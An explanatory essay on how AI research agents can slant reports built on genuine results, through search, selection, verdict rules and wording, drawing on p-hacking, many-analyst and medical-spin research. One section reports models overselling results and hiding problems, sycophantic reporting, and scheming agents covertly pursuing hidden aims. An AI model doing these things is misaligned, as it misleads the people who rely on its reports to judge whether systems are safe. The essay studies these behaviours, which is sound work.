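# Slanted interpretation of genuine AI research results

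## What does it mean to slant a true result?

An AI agent is a language model that can read files, write and run code, and work through many steps without a person directing each one. A research agent usually finishes by writing a report, which can mislead even when the data are real and the calculations are correct. Slant here means a misleading choice of analysis, result, conclusion or wording in such a report, whether or not anyone intended it.

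In an invented example, a company asks an agent whether a new way of training a language model (method B) is better than the company's current way (method A). The agent trains a model each way and scores both out of 100 on six benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions.

| Benchmark (invented scores) | Method A | Method B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 61 | 70 | +9 |
| Coding | 48 | 52 | +4 |
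| Logic puzzles | 55 | 57 | +2 |
| Reading | 80 | 78 | −2 |
| Factual recall | 72 | 68 | −4 |
| Translation | 66 | 60 | −6 |

The agent could use these scores to report that method B improves reasoning, citing gains on all three reasoning benchmarks, including nine points in arithmetic. It could also report that method B damages language ability, citing losses on all three language benchmarks, including six points in translation. Every number in either report would match the agent's files, but a reader would need the whole table to see that the average across the six benchmarks changed by half a point.

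### Search, selection, verdict, wording

Slant can enter such a report at four points. The first is the search, meaning which analyses the agent runs. Suppose it tested arithmetic and translation first and found B ahead on one and behind on the other. Testing coding and logic next would add gains to the table, while testing reading and factual recall would add losses. The agent could also retrain B at five settings and leave A at its default, which gives B five chances to do well and A only one.

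An agent's interpretation of one result affects what it tries next. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) logged agents studying whether immigration lowers public support for the welfare state. Some agents had instructions that stated an anti-immigration belief, and some had instructions that stated a pro-immigration one. Two agents with opposite instructions got almost the same small negative estimates from a basic analysis. The anti-immigration agent read them as a sign that immigration reduces support. The pro-immigration agent attributed them to differences between countries and added controls for those differences. Such controls are ordinary good practice, so it is hard to object to adding them.

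After the search, the agent selects which results to report. In the invented case, it might drop the language benchmarks or move them to an appendix. In machine-learning research, one form of this is post-hoc selection bias. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025) examines whether automated research systems evaluate many candidate models on the test data and then report only the best scores. Every score contains some luck, and the highest of many scores tends to contain more of it than a typical one. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner compared methods devised by AI agents with ideas from experienced human researchers. They disclosed that the agents' figure was the best of roughly 150 scored methods, and that taking a maximum over noisy evaluations biases the figure upwards. This disclosure lets readers discount a number that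 is correct but would otherwise mislead them.

The verdict is the claim that the agent draws from its numbers, and it depends on a rule that is often unwritten. If B only needs a higher average, it wins by half a point. If it has to win on most of the benchmarks, it ties three to three, and if it must not lose on any, it fails. Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, treat this step as a separate layer from the design of the analysis. As an illustration, they give the rule that a hypothesis has support if four of six estimates are negative and statistically significant. Such a rule bases the conclusion on the numbers, provided the analyst sets it before seeing them.

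Wording is the last step at which a result can be slanted. The arithmetic score rose from 61 to 70, which the agent can describe as a nine-point gain, a score 15 per cent higher, or 23 per cent fewer wrong answers. All three are true, but they give different impressions. Medical researchers use the term *spin* for reporting that makes a result look more favourable than it is. Slant is a broader term that also covers making a result look less favourable than it is, as the report on B's damage to language ability does.

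### Fabrication, error and honest disagreement

A US Department of Health and Human Services rule (HHS, 2024) defines fabrication as "making up data or results and recording or reporting them". An agent that reports a score for a benchmark it never ran has fabricated a result. If an agent averages the wrong column, it has miscalculated. Neither is slant, because someone with the agent's files can show that the number is false.

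One common error looks like fabrication to someone who reads only the paper. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) labelled 256 numerical claims in papers written by AI research agents. Among the claims that lacked proper support, about four in five gave numbers that existed in the agent's files but belonged to a different experiment, metric or run. This error isn't slant either, because the paper makes a false statement about where the number came from.

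Falsification is harder to separate from slant. HHS defines it to include omitting data or results so that the record no longer represents the research accurately, which could cover severe selective reporting. But the rule also exempts honest error and differences of opinion. The National Academies' *Fostering Integrity in Research* (2017) recounts how a commission set up by Congress proposed in 1995 that misconduct should include leaving out a fact so that the statement as a whole presents a significant falsehood, if the researcher meant to deceive or recklessly disregarded the truth. That comes close to a definition of deliberate slant. Scientific bodies objected that the definition was vague, critics feared that it would turn careless citation into misconduct, and the government dropped it. In Britain, the research councils' list of unacceptable conduct included suppressing relevant findings.

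Two analysts can disagree honestly about the same results. If both publish all six scores, one may prefer B because the company sells a coding tool, while the other prefers A because it sells a translation service. They disagree about what matters, and a reader can see where. The same preference becomes slant when the analyst hides the choice or presents it as though the results had forced it. A workable test is whether a reader would substantially revise the conclusion after learning what else the analyst had run and what rule the analyst had applied. The test takes judgement, and careful people will sometimes disagree about the answer.

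This boundary explains why the usual checks miss slant. Rerunning the code shows whether it produces the reported number. In the invented example, it would return 70 for arithmetic every time and would not reveal the missing translation score. As Miao and colleagues point out, a selected analysis may use standard methods, reasonable controls and reproducible code and still be unusual among the analyses that the agent could have reported. A methodological reviewer judges the analysis that was chosen and generally cannot see the others. Tracing numbers to their sources has the same limit. Alfaqeeh and colleagues built a program that does this, and they caution that passing its check does not make the underlying experiment scientifically sound.

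A checker needs a record of the analyses missing from the report, and such records are scarcer than code. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Research Agents*, surveyed 24 working systems for automated research. Code was available for 83 per cent of them, but only 38 per cent came with the random seeds or execution traces needed to reproduce a run.

### The statistics of a selected result

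Much of the evidence on slant comes from fields that test hypotheses statistically. A *null hypothesis* is usually the claim that there is no effect. In the invented example, it would be that the two methods are equally good at arithmetic and the nine-point difference comes from the random numbers used in training. The *p-value* measures how surprising the data would be if the null hypothesis were true. The American Statistical Association (ASA, 2016) informally defines it as the probability, under a specified statistical model, of a summary of the data at least as extreme as the one observed. The statistician Stark (2016) describes the null hypothesis as an explanation on trial, and says that a small p-value casts doubt on it while a large one means that it accounts for the data adequately.

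Many fields conventionally call a result *statistically significant* when its p-value is below 0.05. People routinely read too much into this label. Retraction Watch's *We're using a common statistical test all wrong* (2016) lists the American Statistical Association's principles on p-values, including that a p-value does not give the probability that the hypothesis is true, that it does not measure the size or importance of an effect, and that proper inference requires full reporting.

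The *effect estimate*, here nine points for arithmetic, measures the size of the gain, and the *confidence interval* expresses the uncertainty around it. Suppose that repeated training runs give a 95 per cent interval of 3 to 15 points. Intervals calculated this way contain the true value in 95 per cent of repetitions. Zero lies outside this interval, so the gain is significant at the 0.05 level. For logic puzzles the estimate is two points, and the interval might run from −4 to 8. These data are compatible with both a modest loss and a useful gain, so "B improved logic" and "B had no effect on logic" both overstate them.

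All of this presumes that the analyst chose the analysis without regard to how the data turned out. Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026), in *Inference After Coding Agents*, set out what goes wrong otherwise. Write *q* for an analysis and α for the significance threshold. If the analyst fixes *q* in advance and the null hypothesis is true, then

Pr(*p* ≤ α) ≤ α.

With α at 0.05, a false alarm occurs at most one time in twenty. If an agent inspects the data and then picks *q*, the relevant quantity is the chance of a small p-value *given that the agent picked q*:

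Pr(*p* ≤ α | agent picks *q*).

Nothing keeps this second probability below α. In their example, an agent studies how a minimum wage affects employment and can look at teenagers or adults. It reports on teenagers because their estimated response is larger. The code and the description of the analysis are both correct. But the agent is more likely to report on teenagers in datasets where they showed a large response by chance, so small p-values turn up too often.

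The agent in this illustration could have slanted the result without hunting for a good one, just by looking at the data before settling on the analysis. A *specification* is a complete set of analysis choices (outcome, sample, control variables, model and test). *P-hacking* is trying several specifications and reporting one because it gave the wanted result. The *garden of forking paths* is a more innocent situation, in which many analyses are defensible and the analyst's choice among them depends on the data, even if the analyst runs only one.

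Researchers distinguish *confirmatory* analysis, which tests a hypothesis by a method fixed before anyone sees the results, from *exploratory* analysis, which looks through data for patterns worth testing. Exploration is a normal and necessary part of science, and AI agents are useful largely because they do it quickly. An exploratory finding becomes misleading when an analyst presents it with the p-value and confidence of a confirmatory one.

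### Where an agent's slant might come from

An AI agent may slant a report to please the person it works for. This is usually called *sycophancy*, which Chen and colleagues describe as giving in to a user's stated belief instead of holding to the truth. If the user mentions having invented method B, a sycophantic agent will lead with the arithmetic results.

Training can produce the same report without any cue from the user. Developers train agents partly by rewarding outputs that human or automated graders approve of, and where the graders cannot easily check the work, an impressive write-up may be rewarded as much as a sound one. In Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, one researcher describes working with two earlier Anthropic models that often oversold their work and played down problems, mostly on large or hard-to-check tasks. The researcher attributes this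 to "apparent-success-seeking", a tendency instilled by poor training incentives, rather than to intentional sabotage. The account rests largely on personal experience with unusually difficult work, so it is better evidence that the pattern exists than of how common it is. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) adds that training for human approval removes the mistakes reviewers notice and leaves the ones they are least likely to catch.

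The most troubling possibility is that the agent has aims of its own. Bowkis and colleagues call an agent *scheming* if it covertly and strategically pursues a hidden objective, and they distinguish sabotage by such an agent from errors that mislead without scheming. *Can we safely automate alignment research?* likewise discusses the difficulty of evaluating AI research before it turns to scheming. A scheming agent might favour method B because it expects B to give later models traits it prefers.

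All three agents could submit identical reports on B, and a reader who has only the report can rarely tell which agent wrote it. Experiments can help somewhat, because sycophancy becomes a more likely explanation if the agent's conclusion changes when the user's stated hopes change. Even then, motive is hard to establish. Alizadeh and colleagues explicitly told agents to pick the results closest to a hypothesis, and when one agent's verdicts shifted, they declined to call it intentional manipulation. An agent with none of these motives can also produce a slanted report because of the forking paths.

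Slant is not inevitable. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), reviewers who read the agents' code and raw model outputs found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented results to make a more compelling case. Seven of eleven respondents had expected p-hacking or cherry-picking, but the agents abandoned their initial marketable claims in favour of negative results. Some collaborators complained that the agents had settled on a negative result too early.

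It makes sense to define slant by its effect on the reader, because motive is hard to establish. A company that adopts the wrong training method loses the same amount of money whether the agent was flattering, badly trained or scheming. Motive does matter a great deal for the remedy. It also matters in misconduct cases, where the National Academies note that intent to deceive is often difficult to prove, even against a human.

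The problem has become pressing because agents now carry out whole studies, cheaply and in large numbers. Gunsilius and colleagues cite a survey from February and March 2026 in which 20 per cent of quantitative social scientists, and 39 per cent of economists, regularly used coding agents. In experiments by Miao and colleagues, one complete analysis took about 15 minutes and cost about $1.68. Chen and colleagues report that their agents produced far more methods than a person could check by rerunning them. People who act on such work often see only the write-up, and some of them will be deciding whether an AI system is safe to deploy. In most fields, later studies expose a misleading result when they fail to confirm it. Bowkis and colleagues argue that safety research cannot rely on this kind of correction, because a developer who trusts an overconfident assessment may release a dangerous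 system before anyone finds the mistake.

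## How far can the choice of analysis move the answer?

Suppose that method B in the invented example is really no better than method A. A single test fixed in advance still has a probability α of giving a *false positive*, a significant result that comes from luck. If the agent runs *k* independent tests, it avoids a false positive in all of them with probability (1 − α)^k. Otherwise it has at least one significant result to report:

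Pr(at least one false positive) = 1 − (1 − α)^k.

Running more analyses also raises the best estimate the agent can report. Suppose each of *k* estimates equals the truth plus independent, normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ. Let Φ(x) be the chance that one noise term falls below x standard deviations. The chance that all *k* do is Φ(x)^k, which is the distribution of the largest noise term. Its mean is how far the best estimate exceeds the truth on average, in units of σ.

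| Analyses tried, *k* | Chance of at least one false positive (α = 0.05) | Expected lead of the best estimate over the truth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0 |
| 5 | 23% | 1.16σ |
| 20 | 64% | 1.87σ |
| 100 | 99.4% | 2.51σ |

The false positives in the table include results in both directions. An agent that wants B to win can use only the half that favour B, so 20 tests give it a 40 per cent chance of finding at least one.

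The best estimate's lead over the average estimate grows quickly with the first few analyses and then slowly. Going from one analysis to five adds about as much as going from five to sixty. Suppose models A and B are equally good, and the score from a single training run varies with a standard deviation of two points. If an agent trains A once but trains B at five equally good settings and reports B's best score, B will come out 2.3 points ahead on average. With 20 settings, the average lead is 3.7 points.

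Analyses of the same data are seldom independent, and correlation between them usually makes both problems smaller. If two tests always agree, running the second leaves the chance of a false positive at 5 per cent. If every pair of estimates has the same correlation ρ, part of the noise moves them all together and adds nothing to the lead of the one selected. The expected lead is then the figure in the table multiplied by √(1 − ρ), so a correlation of 0.75 halves it.

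If an analyst runs *k* tests, each at a threshold of α, the chance of at least one false positive cannot exceed *k* × α, however the tests are correlated. The Bonferroni correction therefore lowers the threshold for each test to α/*k*, which keeps the overall risk at or below α. But readers can apply the correction only if they know *k*, which a selective report leaves out.

### Four ordinary liberties

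In *False-Positive Psychology*, Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011) estimated how often a typical psychology experiment would produce a false positive if researchers could choose among several analyses. For each scenario, they generated 15,000 samples of random numbers with no real effect, starting with 20 observations in each group. They counted the samples in which at least one of the permitted analyses was significant at the 0.05 level.

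| What the simulated researcher may do | False positives |
|---|---|
| Test either of two outcomes (correlated at 0.5) or their average | 9.5% |
| Add ten observations per group if the first test fails, then test again | 7.7% |
| Control for gender, or let the effect differ by gender | 11.7% |
| Run three conditions and report all three or any two | 12.6% |
| Choose outcomes and add observations | 14.4% |
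| Choose outcomes, add observations and use gender | 30.9% |
| All four | 60.7% |

The rate in the top row is lower than the 14.3 per cent that three independent tests would have given, because the tests are correlated. Each liberty looks minor on its own, but together they make a false positive more likely than not. A stricter threshold helps, but a researcher who used all four liberties would still get a false positive 21.5 per cent of the time at the 0.01 level.

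Stopping data collection when the result looks good is more harmful than many researchers expect. In another simulation, the researcher began with ten observations per group and ran a test after adding each new observation per group, stopping when the result was significant or each group reached 50. This gave a false positive 22 per cent of the time. Collecting more data after an early significant result might well have made it disappear.

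Simmons and colleagues also did this with real people. In the short version of their report, 20 students listened to either the Beatles' "When I'm Sixty-Four" or an instrumental track. Those who heard the Beatles were nearly a year and a half younger by date of birth (*p* = 0.040). A song cannot change a birth date, so the difference came from chance and the choice of analysis. In the full version, the researchers disclosed that there were 34 students, some of whom heard a children's song instead, and that they checked the results after roughly every ten participants without a rule for when to stop. They had also asked many other questions and used one answer, the father's age, as a control variable. Without that control, the *p*-value was 0.33. Nothing in the short version was false, and it met the reporting standards of the time.

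The simulations describe a researcher who uses every available liberty and always reports a significant result if there is one. They show what was possible but don't measure how many researchers behaved this way. In *False-Positive Citations*, Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2018) recalled that many researchers, themselves included, readily admitted to dropping outcomes, conditions or participants to reach significance. People thought this was wrong in the way that jaywalking is wrong. When the simulations suggested it was more like robbing a bank, the three decided to write the original paper.

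### One test, many possible tests

When a researcher's choices of analysis depend on the data, a problem known as forking paths, running a single test can be as misleading as running many tests. Gelman and Loken (2013), in *The garden of forking paths*, write a test fixed in advance as T(*y*; φ), where *y* is the data and φ is all the choices about exclusions, controls and comparisons. If those choices depend on the data, the test becomes T(*y*; φ(*y*)).

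In their hypothetical example, a researcher gives Democrats and Republicans a short mathematics test that mentions either health care or the military. The hypothesis is that context matters, so Democrats will do better on the health-care version and Republicans on the military one. The researcher looks at the results and sees the pattern more clearly among men. This makes sense if men are more ideological, so the researcher runs one statistical test, on the men's scores. If the pattern had been clearer among women, the researcher would have tested the women's scores instead and reasoned that women are more sensitive to context.

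Suppose context has no effect, and the results for men and women are independent. Each group then has a 95 per cent chance of falling short of significance. The researcher always tests the group with the stronger pattern, so the test comes out non-significant only if both groups fall short, which has a probability of 0.95 × 0.95, or 90.25 per cent. The false-positive rate is therefore 9.75 per cent, the same as if the researcher had tested both groups and hidden the weaker result. If the researcher would also have considered the interviewer's sex, there are four groups to choose from and the rate rises to 18.5 per cent.

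Gelman and Loken find the same pattern in published work. One study related men's arm circumference to their views on redistributing wealth. Its main result was not significant for American students on the scale used in Denmark, but became significant when the researchers removed two questions that seemed unreliable in the United States. Removing unreliable questions can be sensible, but the researchers might have kept them if the full scale had given a significant result.

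Gelman and Loken defend criticising people for tests they never ran, because a *p*-value is already a statement about data that nobody observed. Anyone who relies on one therefore has to consider what the analyst would have done with such data. Some choices made after seeing the data do no harm. If the researcher had tested only men because more men completed the survey, and completion had nothing to do with the scores, the false-positive rate would have stayed at 5 per cent. Gelman and Loken also accept that forking paths would matter much less with large effects, large samples and precise measurements.

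### Many teams, one dataset

These calculations show how an analyst can find an effect that does not exist, but not how much competent analysts' results differ when nobody is trying to get a particular answer. Many-analyst studies measure this by giving independent teams the same data and hypothesis.

In *Many Analysts, One Data Set*, Silberzahn and colleagues (2018) asked 29 teams whether football referees were more likely to give red cards to players with dark skin. Twenty teams found significant evidence of bias and nine did not, according to *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026). The estimated odds of a red card for a dark-skinned player ranged from 0.89 to 2.93 times those for a light-skinned one. No two teams used the same specification. The split between 20 and nine somewhat overstates the disagreement, because two similar estimates can fall on opposite sides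 of the significance threshold, but the wide range of estimates is harder to dismiss.

Brain imaging data go through many processing steps before anyone tests a hypothesis. In *Variability in the analysis of a single neuroimaging dataset by many teams*, Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues (2020) had 70 teams test nine hypotheses on one set of scans. No two teams processed the data the same way, and their conclusions varied considerably.

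Breznau, Rinke, Wuttke and colleagues (2022), in *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis*, tried to find out where such differences come from. They recruited 161 researchers in 73 teams to test whether immigration reduces public support for social policies. The teams received survey data from 31 countries, with six questions on whether government should provide things like health care and pensions. Each team first reproduced a published analysis, then submitted a plan for its own. The organisers promised co-authorship to everyone who finished, whatever they found, so no team needed a striking result.

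The teams produced 1,253 estimates. A little over half did not differ significantly from zero, a quarter were significantly negative, as the hypothesis predicts, and 17 per cent were significantly positive. Some teams drew separate conclusions for two measures of immigration, bringing the total to 89. The teams supported the hypothesis in 23 of these, rejected it in 54 and called it untestable with these data in 12.

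Breznau and colleagues then identified 107 decisions that at least three teams had made. These decisions, together with the researchers' expertise and beliefs, left 95.2 per cent of the variation in the estimates unexplained. No short list of choices predicted the estimates, although the data and the team's code determined each one. A choice that lowered the estimate in one specification could raise it in another, and only combinations of choices made much difference.

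The teams' conclusions did not follow closely from their own estimates either. The share of a team's tests that statistically supported its conclusion explained only about a third of the variation in conclusions. The organisers set no rule for reaching a verdict, so each team decided what counted as support, and many used "reject" for results that were inconclusive. Two teams with the same mix of estimates could therefore report different findings, even though neither had done anything improper at the search or selection stage.

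Researchers may have picked these datasets because they expected analysts to disagree about them. Aczel and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences*, give a better idea of the typical case. They drew a stratified random sample of 100 published studies and had at least five analysts independently re-examine one claim from each, producing 504 reanalyses. They compared effect sizes using Cohen's *d*, which expresses a difference between groups in standard deviations. Only 34 per cent of the new estimates fell within 0.05 of the original, and 57 per cent fell within 0.20. Conclusions held up better. In 74 per cent of the reanalyses the conclusion agreed with the original, while 24 per cent found no effect or were inconclusive and 2 per cent found the opposite effect.

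So analysts quite often disagree about whether an effect exists, but rarely about its direction. The immigration study, with many significant estimates on both sides of zero, looks like an unusually bad case. All the reanalysts agreed with the original conclusion for 47 per cent of experiments but only 27 per cent of observational studies, which usually leave analysts more choices. These figures may understate the disagreement, because the reanalysts could see the published studies and may have stayed close to the original methods.

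### Do analysts find what they already believe?

The many-analyst studies give little evidence that analysts drift towards the answers they prefer. Breznau and colleagues asked researchers beforehand about their attitudes to immigration and whether they believed the hypothesis, and found that neither was significantly related to their estimates or conclusions. Bertran and colleagues note that prior beliefs were also only weakly related to results in the red-card study.

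Borjas and Breznau (2026), in *Ideological bias in the production of research findings*, reanalysed the immigration experiment and reached a different conclusion. They grouped 71 teams by whether their members had wanted immigration laws relaxed or tightened. On average, the 31 pro-immigration teams estimated that immigration slightly increased support for social policy (0.014), while the nine anti-immigration teams estimated that it slightly reduced support (−0.019). The difference was clearer among significant results. By a one-sided test, 11.9 per cent of the anti-immigration teams' estimates were significantly negative, compared with 2.8 per cent of the pro-immigration teams'.

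When Borjas and Breznau controlled for the researchers' academic disciplines, experience and team size, the gap in average estimates grew from 0.033 to 0.085 (*p* = 0.008). They traced about two-thirds of this larger gap to combinations of five choices:

- whether to merge the survey questions into one outcome
- whether to measure immigration as the number of immigrants in a country or the yearly change
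- whether to use a multilevel model, which allows for differences between countries and years
- whether to include every country
- whether to include the 2016 survey

Only anti-immigration teams used the combinations that tended to give the most negative estimates, and only pro-immigration teams used those that tended to give the most positive. But the 71 teams used 58 combinations, so each extreme one may come from only one or two teams, which makes the pattern less striking.

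Borjas and Breznau attribute the conflict with the 2022 paper to its statistical model, which tested whether beliefs predicted estimates among teams that had made similar analysis choices. If beliefs affect estimates through those choices, holding the choices constant removes the effect the model is supposed to detect. This reasoning is sound, but it cannot be the whole explanation, because the 2022 paper also compared attitudes directly with each team's average estimate, without holding the choices constant, and found no clear relationship either. The large gap appears only after controlling for discipline.

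Auspurg and Brüderl (2026), in *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Finding*, object to that control. Borjas and Breznau had sorted teams by discipline, and four teams ended up in categories of their own. A model with a separate term for each category can fit a lone team perfectly, so these four teams had no influence on the estimated effect of ideology. Their 80 estimates happened to contradict the hypothesis. When Auspurg and Brüderl changed the coding so that these teams affected the estimate, the effect was no longer significant. They call the original coding an error. Borjas and Breznau (2026), in their reply *A Lack of Robustness in Robustness Checking from Auspurg and Brüderl*, call that claim false and stand by their conclusions. A version of the reply posted in June 2026 adds that Auspurg and Brüderl have rechecked more than ten studies and found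 every one fragile, which might point to a bias of their own.

Borjas and Breznau ran 883 specifications and found a significant effect of ideology in 88 per cent of them, using a threshold of 0.10. Auspurg and Brüderl ran 84 and found a significant effect in only three, according to *No evidence of ideological bias in immigration research*, a blog post that quotes their comment at length. Both pairs worked from the same experiment but disagreed about which specifications were reasonable, and their choice of specifications determined the answer before they ran any. The statistician Andrew Gelman, in *The new rule in economics*, pointed out that a table in the reply marks results as significant at 0.20. Economists often use 0.10, but 0.20 is very unusual.

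The evidence that ideology moved these estimates is therefore weak. The raw gap is small, there were only nine anti-immigration teams, and the main result depends on a disputed control. Borjas and Breznau describe their work as exploratory. Miao and colleagues put the gap between human teams at 0.028 and used it as a benchmark for AI agents, but their figure comes from the same experiment, so it is not independent support.

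The many-analyst studies also do not show that motives are harmless. The immigration experiment removed most of the usual reasons to want a particular result, and Breznau and colleagues acknowledge that collecting plans in advance may have reduced bias. Ordinary publishing is different. Jelveh, Kogut and Naidu (2022) predicted economists' political leanings and compared them with the economists' published estimates on subjects such as the minimum wage and trade unions. The estimates tended to favour policies that matched the economists' predicted politics. But the economists had also chosen their own questions and data, and Jelveh and colleagues could not rule out every other explanation.

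Aczel and colleagues found that the original effects averaged 0.73 standard deviations, while the reanalyses averaged 0.49. This gap may reflect the wish for a publishable result more than politics. The original authors may have favoured analyses that gave large effects, and the reanalysts may have leaned towards smaller ones because a reanalysis that merely agrees is less interesting.

The spread of estimates matters more than its cause when we judge an analyst who does want a particular answer. Teams of qualified researchers, with no reward for either result, produced significant estimates on both sides of the immigration question. Someone who wanted to argue either side could have picked a specification that supported it and defended it as the work of competent researchers. An AI agent that knows which answer its user hopes for can explore the same range in an afternoon and choose from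 it.

### Different answers or different questions?

The spread would be less worrying if the teams were answering different questions. In the red-card study, a team could compare all dark-skinned players with all light-skinned players to see who gets more red cards. Or it could compare only players in the same position, which comes closer to showing whether referees treat similar players differently. If dark-skinned players more often play in positions where red cards are more common, the two estimates should differ, and both can be correct.

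Statisticians call the quantity an analysis is meant to estimate its *estimand*. The hypothesis in the immigration study did not specify the estimand. A large immigrant population might affect public opinion differently from a sudden rise in immigration, and people might come to oppose unemployment benefits but not public health care. Sixteen teams reported separate conclusions for the two measures of immigration, which suggests they saw them as separate questions. Of the five choices that Borjas and Breznau identified, two change what the team is measuring, two change which countries or years the answer covers, and only the multilevel model is purely a choice of method.

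Vague hypotheses probably account for a good part of the spread, but nobody has measured how much in the human studies. Aczel and colleagues consider them a plausible source of disagreement but say they could not test the idea. Vagueness is unlikely to explain all of the spread, since Bertran and colleagues fixed the estimand for their AI analysts and still got estimates on both sides of zero.

Where the reply is correct, the estimates measure different things, so averaging them would make little sense. A good report should instead name the quantity it estimated. "Support for unemployment benefits fell in countries where immigration rose quickly" is a narrower claim than "immigration reduces support for the welfare state", and much easier to check. An analyst who estimates several quantities and then reports the most convenient one as the broader claim has slanted the result, even if each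 estimate is correct for the quantity it measures.

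## How do emphasis and wording mislead when the numbers are right?

An analyst can choose a sound specification and report every estimate correctly, but still describe the results misleadingly. Medical researchers have studied this closely, partly because they can compare the write-up of a clinical trial with its *primary outcome*, the measure that will decide whether the treatment worked. Investigators normally name this measure before the trial starts. If the difference on it is not statistically significant, a reader can see how far the write-up departs from the main result.

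In *Reporting and interpretation of randomized controlled trials with statistically nonsignificant results* (2010), Isabelle Boutron and colleagues define spin as "specific reporting strategies, whatever their motive" that either stress a treatment's benefit when the primary outcome showed no significant difference, or draw attention away from non-significant results. They left motive out because, as MinnPost (2010) reported, they could not tell from the published papers whether the authors meant to mislead or had misunderstood the statistics.

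### One trial, two abstracts

Jankowski, Boutron and Clarke (2022), in *Influence of the statistical significance of results and spin on readers' interpretation*, wrote several abstracts for an imaginary trial of two back-pain drugs, Naranex and Bulofil, in 120 patients. The primary outcome was disability on a 24-point questionnaire. Scores improved by 4.87 points with Naranex and 3.56 with Bulofil, a difference of 1.31 points (95 per cent interval −0.08 to 2.70, *p* = 0.06). The plain abstract reports no statistically significant difference in its conclusion. The spun abstract gives the same numbers, but its title says that Naranex improved patients' condition.

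The spun abstract then reports that Naranex led by 2.4 points (*p* = 0.02) in a *subgroup*, the patients who took their medicine as directed. With enough ways to divide 120 patients, some group will do well by chance. The comparison is also weak because randomisation makes the two full groups alike but doesn't ensure that the people who keep taking one drug resemble those who keep taking the other.

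Stressing a *secondary outcome* works in a similar way. Pain intensity was a secondary outcome in the imaginary trial, and the overall difference was not significant (*p* = 0.07). The spun abstract omits that result and gives only the one for women (*p* = 0.04). *Caught in the Web of Words* (Yun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) includes a real example from a trial of two breast cancer drugs. The new drug did not significantly delay the disease's progress. But among patients whose tumours responded, who made up only 17.5 per cent of either group, the typical response lasted 19.0 months with the new drug and 10.8 with the old one. The trial's investigators concluded that the results slightly favoured the new drug.

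Authors can also report the change within one group. "Patients taking Naranex improved by almost five points" is true, but patients taking Bulofil improved by more than three and a half, and some of them might have improved with no drug at all. A subtler version is to test each group separately. In *Level and Prevalence of Spin in Published Cardiovascular Randomized Clinical Trial Reports*, Khan, Lateef and colleagues (2019) found that some authors reported a significant improvement in the treated group but not in the comparison group, and took this as a sign of benefit. Only a direct comparison of the groups can test whether the treated group improved more.

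Some authors treat a non-significant difference as proof of equivalence. The breast cancer abstract says that the new drug "was as effective as" the old one at delaying progression. The interval around that result runs from a 26 per cent lower rate of progression to a 14 per cent higher one, so the new drug could have been usefully better or somewhat worse. To show equivalence, investigators must decide beforehand how large a difference they would tolerate and then find that the whole interval lies within it. *'Spin' in published biomedical literature* (Chiu, Grundy and Bero, 2017) reviewed 35 reports on spin, several of which identified false equivalence as the most common technique in trials with non-significant results.

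Causal language is the typical problem in studies that do not assign treatments at random. If patients who choose physiotherapy recover sooner, "physiotherapy speeds recovery" may be wrong, because healthier patients may be more likely to choose it. Chiu and colleagues cite a sample of 128 abstracts of non-randomised studies in which 53 per cent used causal wording. In another sample, 56 per cent of observational studies recommended a change in medical practice, and most of those did not say that a randomised trial should come first.

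The simplest technique is to leave an unwelcome result out of the abstract. Chiu and colleagues describe a sample of 43 wound-care trials in which 32 papers reported at least one non-significant outcome in the main text, but only 12 abstracts mentioned any. The full paper still reports the result, but many people don't read that far. Yun and colleagues cite research that found clinicians were 2.4 times as likely to read the abstract as the whole paper.

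Removing spin can introduce slant in the other direction. When researchers rewrote the breast cancer abstract to make it neutral, they concluded that the new drug "was not more effective". The data do not support that either, because the interval extends to a 26 per cent lower rate of progression. "The trial did not show whether the new drug was more effective" would fit the data better. Boutron's definition covers only wording that favours the treatment, so a coder using it would find no spin in the rewritten version.

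### How common is spin?

Boutron and colleagues searched for reports of randomised trials published in December 2006 and found 72 with a clearly identified primary outcome that was not significant. Khan and colleagues applied the same scheme to 93 heart trials published between 2015 and 2017 in six leading journals, including *The Lancet* and the *New England Journal of Medicine*. In each study, two readers checked every paper section by section.

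| Section with spin | 72 trials, December 2006 | 93 heart trials, 2015–2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Title | 18% | 11% |
| Abstract: results | 38% | 41% |
| Abstract: conclusions | 58% | 48% |
| Main text: results | 29% | 38% |
| Main text: discussion | 43% | 38% |
| Main text: conclusions | 50% | 54% |

Some spin appeared in 57 per cent of the heart-trial abstracts and 67 per cent of the main texts. All of these papers had passed peer review at selective journals. In both samples, spin was more common in the conclusions than in the results, which would make sense if authors feel bound by their numbers but freer when they interpret them.

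Much of this spin was mild. Khan and colleagues also graded the conclusions, rating them "high" only if they did not acknowledge the non-significant primary outcome, expressed no uncertainty and did not call for further trials. Five abstracts and eight main texts were rated high. Most of the others were rated "low", which could mean that the authors admitted the main result was not significant and then emphasised something more encouraging. Chiu and colleagues found high spin in 30 per cent of abstracts across several earlier reviews that used a similar scale.

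The evidence that commercial sponsors are to blame for spin is weak. Khan and colleagues found no association between spin and industry funding or declared conflicts of interest. *Evaluation of spin in abstracts of papers in psychiatry and psychology journals* (2019) reports spin in 56 per cent of 116 trials and no link with industry funding, although only twelve of the trials disclosed such funding, too few to rule out a link. Researchers without a commercial interest may still want their results to sound successful.

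Counts in other samples vary widely. *Spin in Randomized Controlled Trials in Obstetrics and Gynecology* reports spin in 33 per cent of abstracts. Tier, Verveer and colleagues (2026), in *Ninety-Seven Percent of Trials Investigating Robotic Interventions in Physiotherapy Contained Abstract Spin*, found at least one item of spin in nearly all of 160 trials. Their checklist counts failure to mention adverse events as spin, and 90 per cent of the abstracts did not mention them. That omission matters, but it is very different from claiming that a failed treatment works. A more comparable figure from the same study is the 77 per cent of abstracts that presented non-significant results too enthusiastically.

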